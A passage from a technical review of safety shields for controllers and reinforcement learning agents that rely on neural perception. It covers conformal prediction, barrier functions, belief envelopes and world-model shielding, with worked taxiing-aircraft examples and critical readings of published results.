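Raising the coverage to 99 per cent reduces the expected misses from 50 to 10. If the shield still allowed the left turn in 200 frames, at most 5 per cent of these would be misses. But the larger prediction sets block more turns. If the shield allows the left turn in only 50 frames, the bound is 20 per cent, hardly better than before. To find the real figure, a designer has to count misses separately for each action the shield allows, using images from the shielded agent.

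### Checking every state within an error radius

Position and speed are continuous in many systems, so there is no finite list of states to look up. Engineers often describe the safe region with a barrier function *h*, which is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. The controller may let *h* fall, but only at a rate that shrinks as the system approaches the edge. A simple version of this condition is

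$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\beta h$$

where β sets how quickly the system may approach the edge.

For the taxiing aircraft, let *y* be the distance to the left of the centreline in metres, and assume the controller directly sets the sideways speed *u*, positive to the left. The left edge is at 8 metres, so *h* = 8 − *y*, and the condition becomes *u* ≤ β(8 − *y*). With β = 0.5 per second, an aircraft 6 metres left of the centreline may move further left at up to 1 metre per second.

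Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend this method to systems that only have an estimate of their state. A single control input must satisfy the condition in every state consistent with the estimate, just as a single action must be allowed in every state of a prediction set. If the estimate is ŷ and the error is at most *r*, the worst case is the position closest to the edge, so

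$$u \le \beta(8-\hat{y}-r)$$

With an error radius of 1.2 metres, as in the earlier example for continuous states, the limits on the sideways speed are as follows:

| Estimated position | Limit if the estimate were exact | Limit with a radius of 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m left | 2.5 m/s to the left | 1.9 m/s to the left |
| 6 m left | 1.0 m/s to the left | 0.4 m/s to the left |
| 7 m left | 0.5 m/s to the left | At least 0.1 m/s to the right |

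In the last row, the aircraft may already be past the edge, so the controller has to steer back. The right edge imposes a similar limit in the other direction. The two limits would contradict each other only if the radius exceeded 8 metres, half the width of the taxiway, and the controller would then have no allowed action.

In more complicated systems, checking every possible state is too slow. Dean and colleagues instead evaluate the condition at the estimated state and subtract a safety margin. The margin is the error radius times a bound on how fast the condition's terms can change between states. The controller then picks the permitted input closest to the one it would otherwise have used, which amounts to post-shielding for continuous actions.

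This margin can be larger than necessary, which may leave the condition with no solution. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the controller violate the condition but heavily penalises violations in the optimisation. The controller can then always act, but the guarantee does not apply when it uses the slack.

### An error radius from noisy measurements

Dean and colleagues assume a fixed error bound for each measurement and no random noise. In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) get the error bound from data instead. They collect repeated measurements at each point of a grid over the possible states, for instance in a simulator, and use conformal prediction to compute an error bound for each point. They then take the largest bound and add a margin for the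 states between the points.

The margin depends on how much a small change in the state can change the sensor reading, and how much that can change the network's estimate. Suppose every position is within 0.05 metres of a grid point, and a change in position can change the estimate by at most three times as much. The estimate can then differ by up to 0.15 metres between a position and the nearest grid point, and the position itself can differ by up to 0.05 metres. The margin is the sum of these, 0.2 metres. If the largest radius on the grid is 1 metre, the final radius is 1.2 metres.

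This radius has the chosen coverage in every state, so it does not matter which states the controller visits. This avoids the difficulty that stopped Scarbro and colleagues, as long as the simulator produces the same errors as the real sensor. The drawback is that the worst point on the grid determines the radius everywhere. Bounding how much the estimate can change is also hard for a camera, because a small movement can bring a new object into view.

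The aircraft keeps moving between measurements, so Yang, Pappas and colleagues use a larger radius in the barrier condition. If the radius is 1.5 metres instead of 1.2 and the top sideways speed is 2 metres per second, the controller can hold its input for (1.5 − 1.2)/2 = 0.15 seconds before it needs a new estimate. The larger radius lowers the speed limit from 0.4 to 0.25 metres per second for an aircraft estimated to be 6 metres to the left.

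The system provably stays safe in each interval between measurements with probability at least 1 − α, and over *m* intervals with probability at least (1 − α)<sup>m</sup>. In this example, guaranteeing a 95 per cent probability of safety over 30 intervals, or 4.5 seconds, requires an α of about 0.17 per cent and at least 585 measurements at each grid point. Multiplying the probabilities requires coverage in each interval to have probability at least 1 − α given that it held in all earlier ones. Adding the probabilities that coverage fails avoids this condition and gives almost the same result, 94.9 per cent.

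A taxiing aircraft needs far longer than 4.5 seconds. Fewer intervals would be needed if each were longer, but longer intervals require a larger radius, which leaves the controller less room to maneuver. Yang, Pappas and colleagues demonstrate the method in simulation on a small racing car that estimates its position from 64 laser distance readings.

### Hazard maps for a learner

A designer can also give the uncertainty to the agent and let it learn what to avoid. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception*, do this for a simulated rover that crosses a landscape shown in a satellite image. In their method, COPPOL, a neural network first gives every pixel a probability of being hazardous. COPPOL then marks a pixel as a hazard if its probability is above a threshold set by conformal prediction.

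For each of N calibration images, Bethell and colleagues measure the share of hazardous pixels that a threshold leaves unmarked. If R is the average share, they choose the least cautious threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,R + \frac{1}{N+1} \le \alpha$$

With 99 calibration images and α = 10 per cent, the average share of hazard pixels missed in those images may be at most 9.1 per cent. The guarantee is that the expected share missed in a new image is at most α, but it does not restrict which pixels are missed. A map that is perfect in nine images out of ten and misses every hazard in the tenth still has an average of 10 per cent.

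The rover then learns a route on the marked map. It gains 1 point for a step towards the goal, loses 1 for a step away, and loses a further 0.05 for every step. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal. It loses 1.05 points for a step into a marked area, whatever the direction.

Unlike a shield, COPPOL removes no actions, so the rover may enter a marked area if the reward makes it worthwhile. Entering one marked pixel reduces the reward by 2 points compared with an ordinary step forward, while a detour reduces it by 0.1 points for every two extra steps. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the best policy is to drive through a marked strip one pixel wide whenever the way round is more than 40 steps longer. A shield would block that route however long the detour was, and would leave the rover stuck if marked pixels surrounded it.

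Bethell and colleagues tested two versions on images of moon craters and of water. One uses the procedure above. The other runs the network several times with some units randomly switched off, which made the maps more conservative.

| Images | Method | Hazard pixels marked | Marked pixels that are hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craters | Network with a fixed threshold | 10.4% | 44.6% |
| Craters | COPPOL | 43.0% | 26.6% |
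| Craters | COPPOL, repeated runs | 69.3% | 25.7% |
| Water | Network with a fixed threshold | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Water | COPPOL | 98.7% | 86.0% |
| Water | COPPOL, repeated runs | 99.7% | 72.9% |

On the crater images, the two versions of COPPOL found four to almost seven times as many hazard pixels as the fixed threshold, but they still missed 57 and 31 per cent of the hazard pixels. Both rates are higher than any α that a designer is likely to call safe. Whole craters were easier to find than their exact outlines. The more cautious version detected about 80 per cent of the craters, compared with 60 per cent for the fixed threshold.

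With all methods, the rover reached its goal almost every time after about 40,000 training steps. In one crater landscape, it spent about a third of its training time in real hazards with the fixed threshold and a fifth with the basic version of COPPOL. For the more cautious version, the paper reports 0.075 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with its headline claim of a reduction of up to about half.

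Bethell and colleagues also claim that COPPOL is robust to distribution shift. They tested this by adding random noise to the rover's distance inputs, such as the distance to the nearest marked hazard. The satellite image and the hazard map stayed the same, so the test does not show how the network's error rates would change in new light or on unfamiliar terrain.

The rover's movements do not change the satellite image, so the policy cannot shift the distribution of images as it does on the taxiway. But the rover chooses where on the map to drive, and it learns to prefer unmarked ground, where all the missed hazards are.

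## Combining the history of observations with bounded error rates

The conformal shield evaluates each image separately, whereas a belief incorporates information from earlier actions and outputs. Updating a belief requires the observation model, but the designer knows each probability in it only to within an interval. Scarbro and Mangal built a shield that uses the history and allows for these intervals.

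### From one belief to a set of beliefs

The Bayes update of a belief has two stages. The first applies the action's transition probabilities to the old belief, which gives each state *s′* a probability *y*(*s′*). The second multiplies *y*(*s′*) by *w*(*s′*), the probability of the network's output in that state, and rescales the products so that they add up to one.

With a known observation model, *w*(*s′*) is a single number from the table. Scarbro and Mangal let it take any value in its interval. Each choice of values leads to a different belief, so one image turns a single belief into a set of beliefs, and the next update must start from all of them. A belief envelope is a set that contains every belief consistent with the history and the intervals.

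The shield then applies the table of allowed actions, Δ(*s*), to the whole envelope. It allows action *a* if

$$\min_{b \in \hat{B}} \sum_{s:\,a \in \Delta(s)} b(s) \ge \beta$$

Here B̂ is the envelope and β is a threshold the designer chooses. With β = 0.95, an action must be safe with at least 95 per cent probability under every belief in the envelope. A far-left position with a probability of 1 per cent therefore does not block a left turn, whereas it would if it were in a prediction set.

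The envelope also allows the error rates to change within their intervals from one step to the next. This makes the envelope larger than necessary if the true rates are constant, but the shield can update it step by step instead of reprocessing the whole history.

### Bounding the envelope with linear programs

A linear program finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum whose variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves such problems quickly, but the exact set of beliefs does not fit this form. The first stage of the update is linear, but the second multiplies two unknowns, *y* and *w*, and divides by a sum that depends on both. As a result, the average of two reachable beliefs may not be reachable. The number of extreme points can also grow exponentially with the length of the run, because each one can produce new extreme points for different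 combinations of interval endpoints. With 16 states, every output has 65,536 such combinations.

Scarbro and Mangal therefore compute a larger but simpler set, which consists of a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. Each update has four steps:

1. For every state, two linear programs find the lowest and highest possible values of *y*, called L and U.
2. Four linear inequalities replace the product *u* = *yw*.
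3. A change of variables removes the division.
4. For every state, two more linear programs find the lowest and highest possible values of the new belief.

The inequalities in the second step, known as a McCormick envelope, follow from the limits on the two factors. If *y* is at least L and *w* is at least *w*⁻, then (*y* − L)(*w* − *w*⁻) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives the first inequality below, and the other combinations of limits give the rest:

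$$
\begin{aligned}
u &\ge w^- y + L w - L w^- \\
u &\ge w^+ y + U w - U w^+ \\
u &\le w^- y + U w - U w^- \\
u &\le w^+ y + L w - L w^+
\end{aligned}
$$

For the third step, Scarbro and Mangal use the Charnes–Cooper transformation. It multiplies all the variables by the same unknown factor, chosen so that the scaled values of *u* add up to one. These scaled values are the new belief, and the constraints remain linear.

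For 16 states, each update takes 64 linear programs, plus one for every action the shield checks. The simplifications can only enlarge the set, so the shield may block an action that the exact set would allow, but never the reverse. To measure this caution, Scarbro and Mangal compared the envelope with a large sample of reachable beliefs in the taxiing task. On average, an action's lowest probability of being safe was about 5 percentage points lower in the envelope than in the sample. Part of this gap may be due to the sample missing the worst beliefs. With β = 0.95, though, a 5-point difference can easily change whether the shield allows an action.

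### A two-state example

Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with an agent that is in state 1 or state 2 and does not move. It starts with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6 for state 1. The network has two possible outputs, with these intervals:

| True state | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

The probabilities in each row must add up to one, which narrows the intervals. In state 1, output B has a probability between 0.10 and 0.30, so the probability of output A must lie between 0.70 and 0.90. In state 2, the probability of output A must lie between 0.20 and 0.40.

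Suppose the network returns A. The probability of state 1 is lowest if it started at 0.4 and A is as unlikely as possible in state 1 and as likely as possible in state 2:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.538$$

It is highest with the opposite choices:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{27}{31} \approx 0.871$$

An action that is safe only in state 1 is therefore safe with probability at least 0.538, and a shield with β = 0.6 blocks it. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would compute a single belief of 0.727 and allow the action. If the network returns A again, the lower limit rises to 0.671, so the interval shield allows the action too.

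### From one step to a whole run

The first theorem covers a single step. If the true observation model lies within the intervals, then for every action *a* that the shield allows after the history *h<sub>t</sub>*,

$$P\bigl(a \in \Delta(s_t) \mid h_t\bigr) \ge \beta$$

This holds because the envelope contains the correct belief, and the shield has checked the action under every belief in the envelope.

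The second theorem covers H steps. It uses an invariant set C, from which every action in the table keeps the agent inside C with probability at least γ. If the agent starts in C and takes only actions the shield allows, then

$$P_{\text{data}}\Bigl[\,P(\text{the agent stays in } C \text{ for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H\Bigr] \ge \lambda$$

Here λ is the probability, over the random draw of calibration images, that all the intervals contain the true rates. The bound falls to 12 per cent after 20 steps when β = 0.9 and γ = 1.

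The published proof has a gap where it multiplies the one-step probabilities. Multiplying them requires the probability that the action is safe given both the history and that the agent has never left C, but the first theorem conditions only on the history. Its β may therefore include cases in which the agent has already left C and is now somewhere the table allows the action.

As a result, the theorem can fail even in a small system. Suppose an agent starts in C, and its first action leads with equal probability to another state in C or to a state outside. The network returns the same output in every state. The second action brings the agent into C from outside, but takes it out of C from inside. With β = γ = 0.5, the shield allows the first action and then the second, since each is in the table with a probability of at least 50 per cent. An agent that takes both always leaves C within two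 steps, although the theorem guarantees that it stays in C with a probability of at least 6.25 per cent.

The proof works if leaving C is irreversible. The table then allows nothing outside C, because no action leads back, so all of β comes from cases where the agent has always been inside C. An absorbing failure state, which the agent can never leave, is not enough, since C may exclude states from which the agent can still recover. In the taxiing model, an aircraft at the far left and turned outwards is outside C but often returns. A designer can repair the theorem for such systems by recording in the state whether the agent has ever left C, and allowing no action once it has. This at most doubles the number of states. Watson and colleagues avoid the problem when they combine stretches of a taxiing run, because they assume an absorbing error state and, after each stretch, rescale the distribution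 to include only the runs that have not failed.

The proof also requires the agent to choose its actions from the history alone. Suppose the shield allows a left turn because it is 95 per cent likely to be safe. An agent that also sees the raw image might recognise the other 5 per cent of cases and turn left only in those. The controller in the experiments met this requirement because its only inputs were the last ten outputs and actions. But many reinforcement learning agents learn directly from images. The theorem also assumes that an allowed action always exists, so the agent must be able to stop safely when no other action is allowed.

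### Tracking only which states are possible

An older shield, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023), also uses the history but keeps only the belief support, which is the set of states with a probability above zero. To update this set, the designer needs to know which transitions and outputs are possible, but not their probabilities.

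A support is winning if some policy starting from it is certain never to reach a forbidden state. Some tasks also require the policy to reach a goal with probability one. The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow is winning. Because safety must be certain, whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, not on the exact probabilities.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid tasks with an agent that trained for 5,000 episodes. During training, the agent broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 episodes without the shield and in none with it. They also tested whether an agent can later do without the shield. When they switched it off suddenly after 1,000 episodes, the agent went on to commit 1,867 violations during training. When they phased it out by applying it less and less often, the agent committed 27.

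Such a shield is hard to use with neural perception because a network can return almost any output in almost any state. The support then contains states that require different actions, and a state with a probability of 0.01 per cent rules out an action just as one with 49 per cent does. Treating errors that never appeared in the calibration data as impossible keeps the support smaller, but the guarantee fails if one of them occurs.

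### Results on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal compared the shields on four simulated tasks. TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 outputs, with error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured on the real network. Obstacle, in which an agent crosses a grid without hitting anything, has 50 states but only three outputs. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, has 82 states and 82 outputs. Refuel, a grid task with limited fuel, has 344 states and 29 outputs, which do not reveal whether the tank is empty.

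Besides the envelope and support-based shields, the comparison includes three simpler ones. The single-belief shield updates one belief using the estimated error rates. The sampled shield tracks up to 500 beliefs drawn from the range the intervals permit. It is faster than the envelope shield but has no guarantee, because it may miss the worst case. The memoryless shield applies Bayes' rule to the current output alone.

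A neural network trained without a shield chose the actions. If the shield blocked its choice, a random allowed action replaced it. Scarbro and Mangal ran each condition 200 times. In one set of runs, they drew a new random observation model from the intervals for each run. In the other, they searched the intervals for the model that caused the most failures and used it throughout.

The first table shows the percentage of runs that failed, followed by the percentage that got stuck, for the two tasks on which the envelope was fast enough. Each shield uses the threshold β that gave it the fewest failures.

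| Shield | TaxiNet, random | TaxiNet, worst case | Obstacle, random | Obstacle, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 27.0 / 34.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | 7.5 / 78.5 |
| Sampled | 26.5 / 26.5 | 34.5 / 22.0 | 8.5 / 86.0 | 8.5 / 79.0 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 37.5 / 14.0 | 16.0 / 52.5 | 12.0 / 56.5 |
| Memoryless | 8.5 / 91.5 | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1.0 / 99.0 | 2.0 / 98.0 |
| Support-based | 9.0 / 91.0 | 3.5 / 96.5 | 1.0 / 99.0 | 2.0 / 98.0 |

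The memoryless and support-based shields had the fewest failures only because they stopped almost every run. For TaxiNet, the support-based shield found no winning support. Among the shields that let a reasonable number of runs finish, the envelope had the fewest failures.

The envelope's advantage is clear in Obstacle but uncertain in TaxiNet. In the random TaxiNet runs, its failure rate was 25.5 per cent at β = 0.90 but 34.0 per cent at β = 0.95, although a stricter threshold should not cause more failures. The lower figure may partly be luck, since Scarbro and Mangal used the same runs to choose the best of nine thresholds and to report its results. At 0.95, the envelope was hardly better than the single belief, which failed in 35.5 per cent of runs. In another TaxiNet test, with the worst-case model and intervals of various widths, the best failure rates were 27.0 per cent for the envelope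 and 29.5 per cent for the single belief. The envelope got stuck in 19.5 per cent of those runs and the single belief in 0.5 per cent.

The "worst case" is also less severe than a true worst case. It comes from a search of about 100 observation models, with five runs each, for the one that was worst for the envelope where possible. Some of the other shields failed less often with this model than with random ones.

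Even the best failure rates are high for a safety device. Since γ was 1 in all four tasks, an action from the table could never take the agent out of C. Every failure of an agent that started in C therefore began with an action that was not allowed in the true state. The published tables include no unshielded runs, so readers cannot tell how many failures each shield prevented.

On the larger tasks, the envelope was too slow:

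| Shield | CartPole, random | CartPole, worst case | Refuel, random | Refuel, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 0.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 89.0 |
| Single belief | 1.5 / 0 | 3.0 / 0 | 0 / 84.0 | 0 / 58.5 |
| Memoryless | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 | 0.5 / 94.5 |
| Support-based | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | Too slow | Too slow |

In CartPole, one output nearly identifies the state, so the choice of shield makes little difference. In Refuel, every shield could avoid almost all failures, but only by stopping most runs.

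The ranking changes if the designer instead picks the threshold that gives the most completed runs. With random observation models, the agent completed 63 per cent of TaxiNet runs using the single belief and 53 per cent using the envelope. In Obstacle, it completed 42 per cent with the single belief and 31 per cent with the envelope. In Refuel, it completed 97 per cent with the memoryless shield at β = 0.5 and failed in the other 3 per cent, while it completed 62 per cent with the single belief.

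The single-belief shield is also much faster. In TaxiNet, it took an average of 9.4 microseconds per decision, compared with 21 milliseconds for the sampled version and 83 milliseconds for the envelope. With 16 states, the envelope would be just fast enough for an aircraft that takes ten images a second, but adding states increases both the number of linear programs and the size of each one.

### Comparison with the conformal shield

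For a comparison with the conformal shield, Scarbro and Mangal replaced TaxiNet's error rates with those of the network from the earlier simulated taxiing study. Both kinds of shield received outputs for the same simulated images. The table again uses each shield's setting with the fewest failures:

| Shield | Failed / stuck / completed, random | Failed / stuck / completed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
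| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5 / 85.5 / 2.0 | 15.5 / 84.0 / 0.5 |
| Envelope | 32 / 46 / 22 | 39 / 41 / 20 |
| Sampled | 48 / 26 / 26 | 47 / 29 / 24 |
| Single belief | 47 / 15 / 38 | 56 / 3 / 41 |

At 95 per cent coverage, the conformal shield never got stuck, but it failed in about 75 per cent of runs. No setting gave it both few failures and many completed runs. The envelope offered a compromise, and the single belief completed the most runs. The figures for the three belief-based shields are less certain than they appear, because their published error margins correspond to 100 runs rather than the stated 200.

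In this test, the network's errors in each state stayed the same as in the calibration data, which suits the conformal shield. The test also suits the belief-based shields because Scarbro and Mangal drew every output independently given the true state, as Bayes' rule assumes.

### The same glare in every frame

Suppose lasting glare makes the network place an aircraft on the centreline in every frame when it is really at the far left. The belief update counts each output as new evidence, although the outputs after the first add no information.

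Intervals slow this process but do not stop it. Suppose the network was calibrated on 55 images for each state, and reported "centreline" for 44 of the images taken there and 5 of those taken at the far left. Suppose also that both positions start out equally likely and that the aircraft keeps rolling straight. By the estimated rates, a "centreline" output is 8.8 times as likely on the centreline as at the far left, so the single belief in the centreline is 90 per cent after one such frame and 99 per cent after two. The envelope uses the least favourable ends of the intervals, about 55 and 31 per cent, and its lower limit passes 95 per cent after six frames. With β = 0.95, both shields then allow the left turn that takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

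Neither theorem applies here. The interval of up to 31 per cent is for far-left images in general, but the error rate is 100 per cent while the glare lasts. Neither a support-based shield nor the conformal shield would become more confident with each frame, because the first only records which states are possible and the second has no memory. The conformal shield could still make the same mistake in every frame.

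Two simulation studies show that the duration of errors matters, although neither tested a shield. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) simulated a self-driving car that intermittently lost sight of the vehicle ahead, and varied how often the car detected the vehicle and how long each gap in detection lasted. Once the car detected the vehicle about 75 per cent of the time, further improvement did not reduce collisions, whereas the length of the gaps had a much larger effect. Even with poor detection overall, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short. But when a pedestrian crossed the road, frequent brief losses of tracking kept the car from estimating the pedestrian's speed, and it did not brake.

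Watson and colleagues calculated how lighting affects an unshielded aircraft that steers by TaxiNet's outputs. The aircraft almost always started on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and its probability of failing within 40 steps was at most 3.0 per cent in bright light and 55.1 per cent in the dark. When they assumed that the lighting changed at random at every step, the probability was 30.7 per cent. That may be a fair average over many runs, but it is ten times too high for bright light and far too low for darkness.

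Models of perception often assume such independent changes. For example, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) draws the environment's influence from the same distribution at each time step. By contrast, *The missing link* (2021), which explains how to argue that a car's perception is safe, treats sequences of errors as the hazard. In its example, a car repeatedly gets an oncoming vehicle's position wrong, perhaps because of rain or snow, misjudges the vehicle's speed and turns left in front of it. The probability of such a sequence depends on the conditions, so a designer cannot calculate it from the error rate for single frames.

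Correlated errors do not always make a shield overconfident. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) examined a hidden disturbance that affects several features of the same scene. Assuming the errors were independent made the set of plausible states up to 4.6 times larger than necessary, but the set still reached its target coverage. The test used only single scenes, so it does not show that correlated errors across repeated frames are harmless.

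### Allowing for lasting errors

One remedy is to make each interval wide enough to contain the error rates in all lighting conditions. Because the envelope already lets the rates change at every step, it then covers any sequence of conditions, including constant glare, provided that the lighting does not depend on the aircraft's position. The drawback is that the intervals may become too wide to be useful. For an aircraft in one band beside the centreline and pointing straight ahead, Watson and colleagues counted 475 correct outputs in bright images and 39 that wrongly reported it as on the centreline and turned to one side. In dark images, the counts were 125 and 765. An output whose probability could be anywhere in that range gives very little information about the position.

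A designer can instead include lighting in the hidden state, with a separate observation model for each condition, as Watson and colleagues did for bright and dark. Suppose glare is present in 10 per cent of runs, lasts for the whole run, and makes the network return "centreline" whatever the position. Without glare, the network returns "centreline" for 85 per cent of images taken from the centreline and 5 per cent of those taken from the far left. If the two positions are equally likely at first, the belief in the centreline never exceeds 88 per cent, because repeated "centreline" outputs also make glare more likely. A filter that used the same average rates but assumed independent errors would reach 97 per cent after two such outputs.

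This doubles the number of states, so the envelope takes longer to compute. The designer also needs labelled images for every state in every condition, and has to know how often conditions change. The model doesn't cover conditions that nobody anticipated.

If the designer cannot name the conditions, the observation model can depend on earlier errors. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, describes methods that predict each error from the previous one. Some use recurrent neural networks to capture longer patterns. For the taxiing aircraft, the simplest version would make each output depend on the true state and the previous output. The table would then have 3,375 entries instead of 225, and the designer would have to estimate them from labelled sequences, since separate images do not show how long an error lasts.

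## Shielding when the state representation is itself learned

The shields described so far all need someone to specify the states. That is easy for the taxiing aircraft, but for a robot that must not spill an open bag of sweets, nobody can list the states that matter or write down how the sweets will move. An agent can instead learn its own state representation from images, and the shield can use this representation.

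### World models

A world model is a group of neural networks that predicts what will happen to an agent. Its internal state, the latent state, is a list of numbers. Three of its parts matter for shielding:

- The encoder combines the latest image with the previous latent state to compute the current latent state.
- The transition model takes a latent state and an action and returns a probability distribution over the next latent state, without seeing an image.
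- The violation head estimates from a latent state whether the agent is breaking the safety rule.

The encoder, transition model and violation head all learn from recorded runs. Training brings the transition model's prediction closer to the latent state that the encoder computes from the next image. Many world models also learn to reconstruct the image, which pushes the encoder to keep the image's content. The violation head needs one label per image. For the taxiing aircraft, this label would be whether it has left the taxiway, and nobody would have to record its position or heading.

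After training, the transition model can run on its own output. It samples the next latent state from the current one and an action, then repeats this from the sampled state with the policy's next action. Researchers call the result an imagined future. Unlike the learned transition probabilities discussed earlier, which connected known states, these predictions connect states whose numbers have no assigned meaning, such as distance from the centreline.

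### Latent shielding

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, introduced latent shielding, which checks each action as follows:

1. The agent's policy proposes an action.
2. Starting with that action, the world model generates N futures of H steps. The later actions come from the agent's own policy, with a little noise if the designer wants more variety.
3. The violation head checks every latent state, and a future counts as unsafe if it contains at least one predicted violation.
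4. If the share of unsafe futures exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions until one passes. If none does, the agent takes a random action.

With 20 futures and a threshold of 15 per cent, the shield blocks an action if four or more futures are unsafe.

An untrained world model makes a poor shield. If the violation head starts out marking every state as unsafe, the shield blocks the exploration that would correct it. He et al. therefore phased the shield in over the first 30 episodes of their grid task. This leaves the agent unprotected at the start, and it has to commit some violations before the head can learn to recognise them.

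In this task, the agent moved through a grid using 64 × 64 pixel images. The table gives averages over five training runs. The last column gives results for a shield that could look ahead in the simulator itself.

| | No shield | Latent shield | Shield with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid: violations per test episode | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fixed grid: violations in training | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
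| Changing grid: violations per test episode | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Changing grid: violations in training | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |

After training, the latent shield prevented about 87 per cent of violations on both kinds of grid. During training on changing grids, it prevented only 8 per cent.

### Approximate model-based shielding

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the search for another action with a backup policy trained inside the world model to avoid violations. They also added safety critics, networks that estimate violations beyond the last simulated step. The shield can then look 30 steps ahead while simulating only 15, which limits the build-up of prediction errors.

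They aim for a probability of at least 90 per cent that the next 30 steps are safe. The shield generates 512 futures and adds a margin of 9 percentage points for errors in the estimate, so it allows an action only if at least 99 per cent of the futures are safe, meaning no more than five are unsafe.

This risk is calculated assuming that the agent keeps following its own policy after the action, whereas the perfect-perception shield assumes the safest possible behaviour. A shield that uses this risk may therefore block a harmless turn because the agent would later drive off the taxiway, even if the backup policy could have prevented that. The backup policy's actions are not checked in this way.

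### How many futures are enough

Suppose first that the futures came from the real environment. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number *m* needed to estimate the probability of safety to within ε, except with probability δ:

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) set ε to 0.09 and δ to 0.01, which requires 328 futures.

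The futures actually come from a learned model, so their theorem reserves half of ε for the model's error. The required number becomes

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

or 1,309 futures. The 512 they used satisfy the first condition but not the second.

This shortfall matters less than it seems, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose when violations are rare. If five of 512 futures are unsafe, the upper limit of a 99 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval for the risk is about 2.7 per cent. That leaves more than 7 of the permitted 10 percentage points for the model's error. Sampling more futures can reduce the sampling error further, but it does not correct a world model that predicts the wrong futures.

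### Can the model error be checked from images?

The theorem assumes that the learned distribution of the next state is close to the true one in every state. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and allows at most

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2n^2}$$

where *n* is the number of steps. For 30 steps, this is 0.0000045. The model may then misjudge the probability of any event in the next step by at most 0.15 percentage points, which can add up to 4.5 points over 30 steps. An error of one point per step could add up to 26.

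Even with known states, such precision takes a lot of data. In the taxiing model, where each action has three possible outcomes, the 2023 paper's bound for this case comes to tens of millions of tries of each action in each state.

When the agent receives only images, the designer has no true state to compare the prediction with. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the divergence between the predicted and actual distributions of the next latent state is at least as large as the corresponding divergence for the true state. The world model they use, DreamerV3, is trained to reduce a divergence of this kind, which a designer can also measure on new runs.

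The proof requires the latent state to retain everything that the history reveals about the true state. An encoder that returned the same numbers for every image would make the next latent state perfectly predictable but useless for safety. Training the model to reconstruct the image prevents this extreme case, but it does less to ensure that the latent state retains a small hazard, because leaving out a few pixels hardly changes the reconstruction error.

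The measured divergence is also an average over the states in the data, but the theorem requires a bound in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption strong and suggest that it may only have to hold in the states relevant to safety. If the shield works, the agent rarely visits the most dangerous of these states, so there is the least data on them.

A designer can still test the whole chain by comparing predicted risks with the share of recorded runs that ended in a violation. The test doesn't require knowing the true states, but its results apply only to the policy that produced the runs.

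### Results in games and simulated driving

The 2023 study used five Atari games. All three agents in the table used DreamerV3, and one received a penalty for violations instead of a shield. The figures are total violations over 10 million training steps.

| Game | No protection | Penalty | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
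| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shield reduced violations by 21 to 97 per cent compared with no protection, but each figure comes from a single training run. In Enduro, an older agent with neither a world model nor a shield had only 108,000 violations. The shielded agent's best scores roughly matched or exceeded the others', probably because safe play also wins these games.

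The 2024 study used tasks in which safety and reward conflict. A simulated vehicle had to reach a series of goals without entering hazardous areas, and the direct route often crossed one of these areas. The agent would head for the hazard, the backup policy would brake, and the agent would try again. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore added a penalty for predicted violations to the agent's training.

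With this penalty, the shielded agent had 43 to 63 per cent fewer violations than an unshielded agent with a penalty on three tasks, averaged over five runs each. It also earned 10 to 33 per cent less reward. On the easiest task, it still committed 9,354 violations in the first million steps. In runs ten times as long, the total about doubled, so roughly half of the violations came in the first million steps, when the world model is worst.

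These counts show that the shield helps, but they do not test the 90 per cent figure, which applies to the 30 steps after an accepted action.

### Verifying a controller on generated images

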